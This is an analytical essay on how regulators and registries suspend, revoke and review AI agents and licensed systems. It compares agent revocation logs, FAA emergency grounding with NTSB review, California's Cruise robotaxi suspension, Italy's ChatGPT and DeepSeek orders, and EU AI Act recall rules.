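Suppose a hotel downloads the list of revoked agents every five minutes, and an agent is revoked one second after a download. The agent keeps working for 4 minutes and 59 seconds, long enough to make almost 600 bookings at two a second. If revocations happen at random times, they take an average of two and a half minutes to reach the hotel. If the registry published a new list only every ten minutes, the worst case would be fifteen minutes. If the hotel checks an agent's certificate only when it connects, the agent could keep working even longer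 over an open connection.

More frequent refreshes shorten the gap but increase the load on the registry. If 100,000 systems refresh every 300 seconds, the registry handles about 333 downloads a second. Refreshing every ten seconds raises that to 10,000. The hotel could instead check each agent with the registry as it arrives, but if the registry went offline, the hotel would have to turn every agent away or accept agents it could not check. The hotel could reasonably use the cached list for small bookings and require a live check for large payments.

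A fallback for outages can create a much longer gap. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of agents' registrations and revocations. A system that cannot reach the log may rely on a saved proof that the log contains the agent's registration, but this proof remains valid after the agent is revoked. Hood sets no maximum age for the proof, so an attacker who could cut the hotel off from the log might keep using a revoked agent for as long as the outage lasted.

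A service can deliberately delay routine revocations. When a developer deploys a new version of an agent, GoDaddy's service waits 24 to 72 hours before revoking the old version's certificate, according to GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport*. The delay gives customers time to switch but would be far too long if the old version were emptying bank accounts.

### Public logs of agent revocations

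Three designs show what a public log of revocations might contain. Hood's proposal, AGTP-LOG, is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol, a planned communication system for agents. GoDaddy's design document, *Agent Name Service*, describes the log for the service of that name. The broadest design is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets it out as an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. All three use receipts and proofs like those in Certificate Transparency.

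| | AGTP-LOG | Agent Name Service | SCITT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry holds | The agent's identifier, the time, and its old and new status | A signed event in the life of an agent's registration, tied to a domain and version | Any signed statement about a product, or a hash of one |
| Who may write | Only the platform that registered the agent, which also runs the log | The registry; it or another organisation runs the log | Any issuer that the log's policy accepts |
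| Reasons | Free text | A code and optional comments in the revocation request | No set field, but a statement can give them |
| Appeals | No entry type | No procedure yet | No set field, but a statement can record one |
| Status | One author's proposal | In operation at GoDaddy | Approved standard |

Hood presents the platform's control of AGTP-LOG as a safeguard because it prevents an agent from forging or omitting entries about itself. That makes sense for investigating an agent's conduct, but in a dispute over a shutdown, the platform writes and signs the entry about its own contested decision and runs the log. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could backdate entries, refuse valid ones or show different people different logs, but leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

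The Agent Name Service has a similar weakness when one organisation runs both the registry and the log. According to its design document, anyone who compromised that organisation could forge events without an independent check. One remedy is for another organisation to run the log. Another is to publish the log's root hash on a shared ledger that neither the registry nor the log operator controls, which would expose any later rewriting. Companies can also run the whole service on an internal network, where the public cannot see the log.

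The service also relies on the developer to declare the agent's version, and nothing ties that version number to the code that is running. If the registry revoked version 1.2 over a security flaw, the developer could register the same code as version 1.3. The log would show a new version but not whether the developer had fixed the flaw.

The reasons given in these records can be uninformative. A platform using AGTP-LOG could write "policy violation" and satisfy the format. GoDaddy's *Revocation* interface requires one of seven codes, most of which, such as "superseded" and "cessation of operation", suit routine certificate management. The code "privilege withdrawn" could cover anything from fraud to an unpaid bill. Platforms could explain more in the optional comments, but those under the Digital Services Act often choose a vague category even when the law requires specific reasons.

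AGTP-LOG can record that a suspended agent has returned to service, but it has no entry type for filing or deciding an appeal. A reader might not be able to tell whether the agent returned because the platform had made a mistake or because the developer had fixed a fault. Others could define new entry types in a published specification, but the platform would still have to write the entries.

SCITT is better suited to disputes because different issuers can make conflicting statements about the same subject. A registry could log its revocation of an agent, the developer could log an objection under the same identifier, and a reviewer could add a ruling. Anyone looking up the agent would find all three. If the evidence was sensitive, the registry could log only a hash of it. The log also has to record its own admission policy, so an operator that stopped accepting developers' objections would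 have to leave evidence of the change.

SCITT does not require a log to accept objections or a registry to log its revocations. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate SCITT with software supply chains, where a supplier might record a security test or a patch. A shutdown log would need further rules about who may submit statements and what a revocation must contain.

AGTP-LOG is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, and its stated expiry date was 27 November 2026. GoDaddy's service is already running, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* page says that every registered agent has a log entry. GoDaddy's design document says the log follows the SCITT model, so GoDaddy could in principle let developers add their objections, but only registries submit events under the current design.

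## Immediate suspension and fast review of pilot certificates and Cruise robotaxis

An agent registry can revoke a credential with no deadline for outside review. Under US aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot immediately, but another agency must rule within days on whether the case was urgent and within about two months on whether the FAA was right. California used a similar emergency power in October 2023 to take Cruise's driverless robotaxis off the state's roads after a collision for which Cruise held most of the evidence.

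### How the FAA grounds a pilot

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations need FAA certificates. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), the FAA may suspend or revoke a certificate when safety and the public interest require it. Normally it must first give its reasons and hear the holder's answer, and an appeal automatically puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA must still give its reasons, but it can issue the order without first hearing from the holder and make it effective immediately.

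Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency best known for investigating crashes. Until 2000 the NTSB could review an emergency order but not the FAA's claim that there was an emergency, so a pilot usually stayed grounded until the appeal ended. Congress changed this after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* recounts that FAA inspectors criticised his flying at a 1992 show but took two months to file their reports. Doctors then examined him at the FAA's request and found him fit, but the FAA grounded him four months later.

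A pilot now has 48 hours after receiving an emergency order to ask the NTSB to review the claim of urgency. The NTSB must rule within five days, and if it finds no emergency, it stays the order. It must finish the whole appeal within 60 days of filing. The NTSB's detailed rules, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, fill in the steps. If a pilot contests the emergency on the last permitted day and everyone else also uses all the time allowed, the case runs like this:

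| Days after the order arrives | Step |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The pilot has to stop flying |
| 2 | The pilot contests the emergency, which also counts as an appeal |
| 4 | The FAA replies |
| 7 | A judge rules on the emergency |
| 32 | A judge hears the case itself and announces a decision that day |
| 34 | The losing side appeals to the full board |
| 39 | It files its arguments |
| 46 | The other side answers |
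| 62 | The board gives its final decision |

The pilot can contest the finding of an emergency with a short letter. An NTSB judge decides from the papers without a hearing, and nobody can appeal that ruling. The later hearing includes witnesses and an exchange of evidence. A pilot who needs longer to prepare can waive the fast timetable, but remains grounded unless the judge has stayed the order. Either side can ask a federal court to review the board's decision.

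### Whether it was urgent and whether it was right

The judge who reviews the FAA's emergency finding asks whether a stay would probably make flying less safe while the appeal is pending. The judge at the later hearing asks whether the FAA has proved its allegations and whether safety requires the penalty. These questions can have different answers, as in a case described in NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), a proposal to amend the procedure. The FAA accused a pilot of leaving a random drug test early. The pilot passed another drug test at the same facility within about three hours, and the judge granted a stay because this suggested that the pilot was not an immediate danger. The FAA could still try to prove that leaving the first test broke the rules.

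Air Trek, an air carrier, told the NTSB that the FAA had revoked its certificate in an emergency order. The board later found the FAA's case unsupported and awarded the company legal fees. Grounding the carrier immediately might have been sensible if the allegations had been true. Separating the decision to ground a carrier from the decision on whether the allegations are true lets a regulator act on a serious allegation without making its first judgment final.

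The separation works poorly when the alleged danger is itself in dispute. In 2000 the FAA audited a university's training records and found that they did not prove Baird, an aircraft dispatcher, had completed the required hours. Baird responded with certified details of the training. The FAA did not reply, and about five months later it issued an emergency suspension. The judge called this silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the emergency, because the procedure required him to accept the FAA's claim that Baird might be unqualified. The training records could have shown whether Baird was qualified, and therefore whether there was an emergency, but the judge could not consider them on either question until the later hearing.

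If these deadlines had applied to the June 2026 export order, Anthropic would have had until Sunday 14 June to contest the emergency, and a judge would have ruled by 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted the controls. The hearing on how dangerous the bypass was could have come as late as 14 July, after the dispute had ended. Even a judge who assumed the agency's allegations were true would have needed specific allegations to consider, and Lutnick's first letter gave no factual basis for the order.

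### How often reviewers disagree with the FAA

In roughly the first six months of the new procedure, 24 people contested an emergency finding and none obtained a stay. AVweb reports that the chief judge rejected six petitions on procedural grounds and denied the other 18. Asked what circumstances could justify a stay, the judge replied, "It would be hard to think of any". The count is old and small, and in 2003 the NTSB relaxed the test, which had required pilots to show that the FAA had abused its discretion. The drug-test case shows that pilots can now win, but one case is little evidence of how often they do.

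More data exist on how emergency cases end. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 3,742 FAA emergency orders in cases that closed between fiscal years 1990 and 1997. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) gives these outcomes:

| Final outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certificate revoked | 1,691 | 45.2% |
| Certificate suspended | 1,209 | 32.3% |
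| FAA dropped the case | 170 | 4.5% |
| FAA's action reversed | 52 | 1.4% |
| Other or unknown | 620 | 16.6% |

The 1.4% is a share of all the orders, and many holders may not have appealed, so it is not an overturn rate. It also understates how often the FAA's first decision was too harsh. Of the 2,311 cases that began as emergency revocations, 322 ended in a suspension, a milder penalty. These figures don't show how many cases were truly urgent, since a pilot who broke a serious rule may still pose no danger during a two-month appeal.

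The FAA's delays raise more doubt about how urgent these cases were. In half of them, the FAA issued the emergency order more than 132 days after learning of the violation. It acted within ten days in only 4% of cases and within a month in 11%. FAA officials explained that inspectors often do not know at the start that a case will require an emergency order, and that falsified records take time to check. That is reasonable, because an investigation can uncover a danger on its last day. But in half of the cases, FAA lawyers took more than 20 days to issue the order after receiving the case from inspectors. In many of those cases, the FAA could have given the pilot a week to respond without delaying the order.

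Policy also affects what counts as an emergency. In 1990 the FAA decided that someone who lacked the qualifications for a certificate should generally lose it immediately, instead of after an appeal. Emergency revocations rose from 184 that year to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. Emergency orders also made up a larger share of the actions against certificates in the FAA's Southwest region (38%) than in its Southern region (14%). Part of the gap arose because the FAA had to re-examine nearly 200 mechanics whom one examiner in the Southwest had tested improperly.

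Delay has not always counted against the FAA. A pilot named Esser allegedly flew 13 commercial flights in January 1999 with an expired medical certificate. The FAA revoked his pilot's certificate about 17 months later, when his medical certificate was valid again. The chief judge upheld the FAA's finding of an emergency, reasoning that "emergency" can describe a serious situation "without regard to time sensitivity". On that reading, the judge reviews how serious the case is instead of how urgent, which makes the separate review much less useful.

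### The case for and against deference

Most of the criticism concerns the rule that the judge must assume the FAA's factual allegations are true. The Air Line Pilots Association told the NTSB that the rule defeated the purpose of the 2000 law and that a wrong order could deprive a pilot of his or her livelihood. A repair-station association argued that the rule made the review meaningless. Several groups also wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about a violation before it declared an emergency.

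The FAA replied that the fast appeal already exists to test the facts, and that Congress had not meant to replace a 60-day process with a five-day one. It also said it follows published criteria for deciding what counts as an emergency. The NTSB kept the assumption in its final rule, published under the same title in October 2012. The NTSB had only four judges for the whole country, and five days were too few to arrange a hearing and write a reasoned decision. Telephone hearings would be quicker, but judges would find it harder to tell whether a witness was credible.

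These are good reasons not to hold a full hearing within five days, but some critics had asked for less. The National Air Transportation Association suggested, as a minimum, presuming that the FAA's facts were true unless the pilot rebutted them. A law firm proposed that the FAA get this presumption only if it swore that it had found an imminent threat. A judge could apply either rule by reading documents. Baird's certified training details, for example, might have been enough to require an answer from the FAA. But a judge with five days and no witnesses might believe a misleading affidavit and let a dangerous pilot fly.

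The NTSB did make a smaller change, telling judges to accept relevant evidence about whether the case is urgent. Congress had also just required the FAA to give certificate holders the releasable parts of its investigation report, which matters because a pilot with two days to respond has no time to request records. Judges test the FAA's case more thoroughly once the facts are open to dispute, and the full board sometimes overturns their decisions. In 2002, certificate holders won 15 of their 61 appeals to the full board, according to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*, although that count includes ordinary cases as well as emergencies.

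Meeting a legal deadline also depends on having enough staff. The NTSB now has three judges and a vacancy, according to NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges*. In a notice about a possible lapse in government funding from 31 January 2026, the NTSB (2026) warned that it would have to furlough all its judges and could not hold even emergency hearings. A pilot under an emergency order would then have stayed grounded with no review. A law could prevent this by making emergency orders expire if the reviewer misses the deadline, but then a budget dispute could put a dangerous pilot back in the air.

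### The Cruise collision and the disputed video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise showed video of the collision to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at a meeting the next day. The DMV, which issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. The dragging was important because it showed that Cruise's software could start driving with a person trapped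 under the car, whereas the initial collision looked like one that a human driver had caused and a robotaxi could hardly have avoided.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that it cited safety concerns and Cruise's failure to disclose the full details of the collision. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds in the state's regulations:

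- The vehicles were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Public safety required an immediate suspension.

Only the last ground concerns urgency. In its short statement, the DMV did not separately explain why the suspension could not wait for a hearing, though by its own account it had had the full video for eleven days. It may have needed that time to study the footage and question Cruise. But it could also have used a few of those days to send Cruise the misrepresentation charge in writing, keeping the cars off the road in the meantime if it thought they were dangerous.

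In other respects, the DMV's procedure compares well with the June order against Anthropic. The DMV published its grounds the same day and told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement. It also let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a human safety driver, so the company could continue working on its software. But the suspension had no end date, and the DMV would decide whether Cruise had met the requirements.

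Cruise had five days to challenge the suspension, according to a Reuters report in the Times of San Diego. It did not, so no hearing tested the DMV's account of the meeting. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis* reports that Cruise said it was cooperating with the DMV's investigation. A company that needs a regulator's approval to resume business has a strong reason to cooperate instead of fighting, as Anthropic did over the export order.

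### What later investigations established

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it, expecting regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the report was so damaging that it hardly reads as a defence of the company.

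Government agencies later penalised Cruise for what it had left out. California's Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates robotaxi passenger services, imposed a $112,500 penalty in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, for omitting the dragging from crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

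These penalties confirm that Cruise failed to disclose the most important fact about the collision, but they do not settle what the DMV's officials saw on 3 October, because the two federal cases concerned written reports to a different agency. The dispute over the meeting could have been avoided if Cruise had been required to hand over the complete file and the DMV had recorded its hash, because both sides could then have proved which version the DMV received.

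### When the operator holds the facts

The DMV could not have investigated the collision properly without Cruise, which had the car, its video and its software records. A long hearing before suspension is risky in such cases, because an operator that controls the evidence can use the time to present a favourable version, and the regulator may not know what to ask for. A regulator that has found a serious omission can reasonably suspend before a hearing, because it no longer knows how far to trust the operator's other assurances.

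The suspicion should still lead to a demand for specific evidence. The DMV's finding that the cars were unsafe depended on how the software behaved, which engineers could test. Its finding of misrepresentation depended on what happened in a meeting. A software fix would have addressed the first finding and proof that Cruise had played the whole video would have refuted the second, but neither would have resolved both. An agency that suspends a permit on both grounds should tell the operator which one it has to answer to get the permit back.

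The government can also hold facts that the company lacks, such as the report behind the June order. In aviation cases, the FAA has to share its investigation report. If either party disobeys an order to produce evidence, the NTSB's 2012 rules let the judge infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to hand over complete records of a suspected failure and agencies a reason to disclose the reports they relied on.

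### Steps short of a full suspension

On 17 August 2023, about six weeks before the pedestrian's injury, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed. Because this was a request, the reduction depended on Cruise's consent. San Francisco had argued that the state was allowing robotaxis to expand too quickly. The San Francisco *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to make cars meet safety requirements before it authorised their expansion.

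California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The rules do not change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so two state agencies still regulate robotaxi companies.

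The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these as targeted restrictions for use when public safety requires them. For instance, if a company's cars misread lane markings in heavy rain, the DMV can keep them off the road in the rain and let them run on dry days. A mistaken restriction costs the company much less than a mistaken suspension.

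Targeted limits work only if the danger depends on something the regulator can limit. They would have been a poor answer to the Cruise collision because the car dragged the pedestrian slowly, on an ordinary city street, so a speed limit or a ban on certain districts would not have removed the fault. Halving the fleet would roughly have halved the chance of a repeat. The 2023 suspension addressed the fault directly. It left the supervised testing permit in place, which in effect required a safety driver, who could have stopped the car from pulling over. Similarly, when someone finds a way around an AI model's safeguards, limiting the number of users reduces the odds of misuse, but blocking the affected function removes the danger if the block works.

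The rules also create a much faster and narrower order. In an emergency such as a fire, local officials can send robotaxi companies an electronic notice that closes an area to their cars. The companies must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes, and the restriction lasts only as long as the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) lists 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency response provisions. No appeal could be decided in time to affect such an order, but the right to appeal matters less here than for an open-ended suspension because the order is local and temporary. If a company ignores the notice, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

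Other changes should give the DMV better evidence before it has to make an urgent decision. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which creates a record independent of the company. Before deployment, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or ten times as many for heavy vehicles. It must also submit a structured argument that its cars are safe. Companies have to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised cars and the miles their vehicles travel. The mileage lets the DMV compare failure rates, since ten failures in 100,000 miles are far more worrying than ten in 10 million. Most of these figures still come from the company, so the DMV needs a way to check them against police reports or the cars' original records.

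## Italy's ChatGPT order and the recall rules of the EU AI Act

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT throughout the country for about four weeks. The authority published its grounds, as California's regulator did when it suspended Cruise later that year, and told OpenAI what to change to restore the service. The EU's AI Act, whose main enforcement powers began in August 2026, sets out a fuller procedure for taking AI systems off the market. Companies normally get a chance to respond first, but the public may learn less than it did in Italy.

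### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2023), Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows temporary limits of this kind.

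Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, adopted the order alone. The authority's rules permit this when there is no time to convene its four-member board. Such an order retroactively lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April. The rule lets one official act within hours and makes colleagues take responsibility soon afterwards, but it does not replace review by someone outside the authority.

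The published order listed four main accusations against OpenAI. The company had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no age check even though OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13. These reasons were brief, but OpenAI could answer each one. Lutnick's unpublished first letter to Anthropic gave the company no comparable reasons to answer.

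The order restricted data processing but did not mention switching off the chatbot. OpenAI could hardly serve Italian users without processing their data, so it blocked them, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts. OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April, six days after the order.

On 11 April the board set nine conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists in Italian and English. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

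- publish an explanation of how it used personal data for training;
- let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training;
- let users opt out of having their own data used for training;
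- ask users their age.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for stronger age checks by 31 May.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It restored the service that day, two days before the deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The board had written its decision so that the restriction would be suspended as soon as OpenAI complied, without a further vote. Cruise, by contrast, had to wait for the California regulator to decide whether it had done enough.

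### Whether two weeks' notice would have been enough

In the order, the Garante explained why it thought OpenAI was breaking the law, but not why it couldn't wait. The Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino made this criticism three days later in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), noting that the president had signed alone because of "particular urgency" without saying what the urgency was.

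The criticism is fair. ChatGPT had lacked an age check and a privacy notice since its public release in November 2022. The data leak was recent, but the order did not mention it. The Garante could have given OpenAI ten working days to respond and still acted in mid-April.

In the Garante's defence, OpenAI was processing many people's data every day, possibly including children's, and it then had no recognised base in the EU. Within four days of the order, OpenAI offered to meet the regulator, which it might not have done after an informal request.

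However, the conditions for ChatGPT's return weaken the case for urgency. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records how OpenAI met them. The new age check asked for a date of birth, which a child could falsify. OpenAI also told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false information, and offered people a form and an email address in the meantime. If these measures made ChatGPT safe enough to return, the Garante could probably have ordered them with a deadline and left the service running.

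The same authority moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. It asked the two companies behind the service for information on 28 January. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority's full board restricted the service with immediate effect (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The board gave more detailed reasons than in the ChatGPT order. For example, the authority had checked that existing users in Italy could still log in, which contradicted the companies' claim. But the board called the restriction "definitive" while the investigation was still open, and set no conditions for lifting it.

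Unlike OpenAI, the DeepSeek companies had two days' contact with the regulator before the ban. But a company answering a request for information, rather than a proposed ban, may not know which facts will decide the case. The order also cites a privacy policy updated on 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued, a mistake that a reader of a draft might have caught.

### A fine that no court examined

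The Garante continued investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the data leak, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had not properly explained how it used personal data, and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI had also run its 2023 media campaign without agreeing the content with the Garante.

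OpenAI challenged the decision before Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). In March 2025 the court stayed the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full €15 million. OpenAI therefore did not have to pay before the ruling, and the state would get its money if OpenAI lost. A court could not use a guarantee to protect people from a dangerous AI model, because a guarantee cannot undo an injury.

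On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, while the Garante's case was under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the Garante should have handed the unfinished case to Ireland's authority, whatever the kind of violation.

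The court decided only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports criticism from legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

The ruling also does not affect the 2023 order, because it concerned only the fine. Its reasoning would not have helped in March 2023, when no EU authority had yet recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the urgent order in court, but it negotiated ChatGPT's return to Italy before that period ended. As with the June 2026 export order, the restriction ended before any judge reviewed the reasons for it.

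After a court stayed the fine, the Garante removed the decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It may have had a good reason to stop displaying a suspended finding, and copies are still available elsewhere. A transparency log would have kept the decision and added the stay and the annulment.

### When the AI Act allows a withdrawal or recall

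The Garante acted under privacy law. The AI Act works more like the EU's rules on toys or machinery, under which national market surveillance authorities check products and remove unsafe ones. A withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it back from existing customers, takes it out of service or disables it. Recalling hosted software therefore amounts to switching it off.

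As adopted in 2024, the Act deals with these measures in four articles:

- **Article 79** applies when an authority has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can impose a provisional ban or recall in its own country.
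- **Article 80** covers companies that wrongly classify their own system as low-risk to avoid the strictest rules.
- **Article 81** lets the European Commission settle a dispute between countries over a national ban.
- **Article 82** covers high-risk systems that obey every rule and are dangerous anyway. The authority can still demand that the company remove the danger.

Article 82 lets an authority openly identify an unforeseen danger without having to invent a breach. This avoids a problem in the US cases, where officials had to fit a new danger into statutes written for something else.

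In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus, which postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These obligations cover AI used in, for example, hiring and credit scoring. Until they apply, an authority will mostly have to base an order on the Act's transparency duties or its list of banned practices. The omnibus extends that list to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

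The omnibus also moved many cases from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group makes both the system and the model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI also makes the models behind it. National authorities remain responsible for most products that one company builds on another's model.

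### The right to be heard and its exception

A company facing one of these orders has the rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for the order, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before issuing the order, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond.

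The authority can skip this prior hearing if health, safety or another public interest protected by the relevant law makes the matter too urgent. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Even an emergency order must state its exact grounds, so the company has something specific to answer.

Article 18 has two weaknesses compared with the rules for grounding American pilots. First, it sets no deadline for the later hearing or the review, whereas a US judge has to rule on the claimed emergency within five days. Second, the authority reviews its own decision, so a company that wants an outside opinion has to go to court under national law, and some countries' courts are much slower than others.

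The wording of the exception at least favours the company, because it applies only when urgency makes a prior hearing impossible, not just inconvenient. An authority that had known about a fault for two months would struggle to explain why it could not have spent two weeks hearing the company. Stanzione's order would have been hard to defend under this test, at least on the reasons stated in it.

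### One order from Spain to Brussels

Suppose a Spanish company sells software that judges call-centre workers' moods from their voices. It builds the software on another company's model, so Spain's authority handles the case. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The company argues that the exception applies because the software detects dangerous levels of stress, but Spain's authority disagrees.

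If everyone uses the full time allowed and there are no public holidays, the case runs like this:

| Day | Step | What the public sees |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Spain's authority finishes its evaluation and sends the company a proposed order | Nothing |
| 14 | The company's ten working days to respond end, and the authority orders it to fix, withdraw or recall the software | Nothing, unless the authority or company announces it |
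| 35 | The 15 working days to comply end. Spain provisionally bans the software and notifies the Commission and the other member states | Customers in Spain notice if the software stops working |
| 65 | The other states' and the Commission's 30 days to object end. If nobody has objected, the ban counts as justified and the other states must act too | Customers elsewhere begin to notice |
| 95 | If someone objected, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified | The Commission's decision, if it publishes it |

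The evaluation before day 0 has no deadline. The timeline in the table is also based on one hearing for both the order and the ban. If the authority had to hear the company again before the ban, it would need another two weeks.

For most other breaches, the last two steps take much longer. The states and the Commission have three months to object, and the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, so the deadlines fall at about days 126 and 218. The Act uses the shorter periods only for banned practices.

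In an emergency, Spain could skip the hearing and give the company two days to comply. The ban would then start on day 2, objections would be due by day 32, and the Commission would have until day 62 to settle a dispute. The urgency exception brings the ban forward by 33 days but does not shorten the review that follows.

The notification to the other countries must describe the alleged breach and risk, the measure and how long it will last, and the company's arguments. Officials in 26 other countries can therefore read both sides' arguments and question Spain's reasoning. Nobody outside the US government had a comparable role in the order against Anthropic.

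But the company cannot start this review. France's authority can object if it thinks the software is a legitimate safety tool, and the Commission must then decide. If officials in the other countries are too busy to object, one country's provisional ban becomes a measure for the whole EU. The company can still sue in Spain, but it has lost what might have been its quickest route to an outside decision.

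If the Commission rejects the ban, Spain must lift it. By then the company would have been out of the Spanish market for up to 60 days, or about six months for an ordinary breach. Articles 79 and 81 provide no compensation, so the company would have to seek it under other laws.

### What Safety Gate shows and the AI Act leaves out

The right-hand column of the table is sparse because Article 79 requires the authority to notify governments but does not require it to notify the public. The public can see more about ordinary consumer products through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, much of which is open to anyone. A parent worried about a toy can look up its brand and model number, see a photograph, and read about the danger, which country raised the alert and what action it took. The entry can also show which other countries found the product.

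Some AI systems could appear there. A talking toy with an AI model inside is still a toy, and market surveillance authorities use the same alert network for other products that pose a serious risk. The Spanish software would fit poorly because the objection to it concerns workers' rights more than physical danger. An authority may also order a company to alert the public, but it does not have to.

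The AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, in which providers must record whether each system is on the market, discontinued or recalled. This will help customers once the high-risk rules apply. However, providers make the entries themselves, and a status of "recalled" doesn't include the reason. The database doesn't cover systems that break an outright ban.

Trade secrets justify keeping parts of a case file confidential, but not concealing a ban. Spain's authority could publish the software's name and version, the rule it broke, the measure taken and the date without revealing how the software works. Safety Gate routinely publishes this kind of information against manufacturers' wishes.

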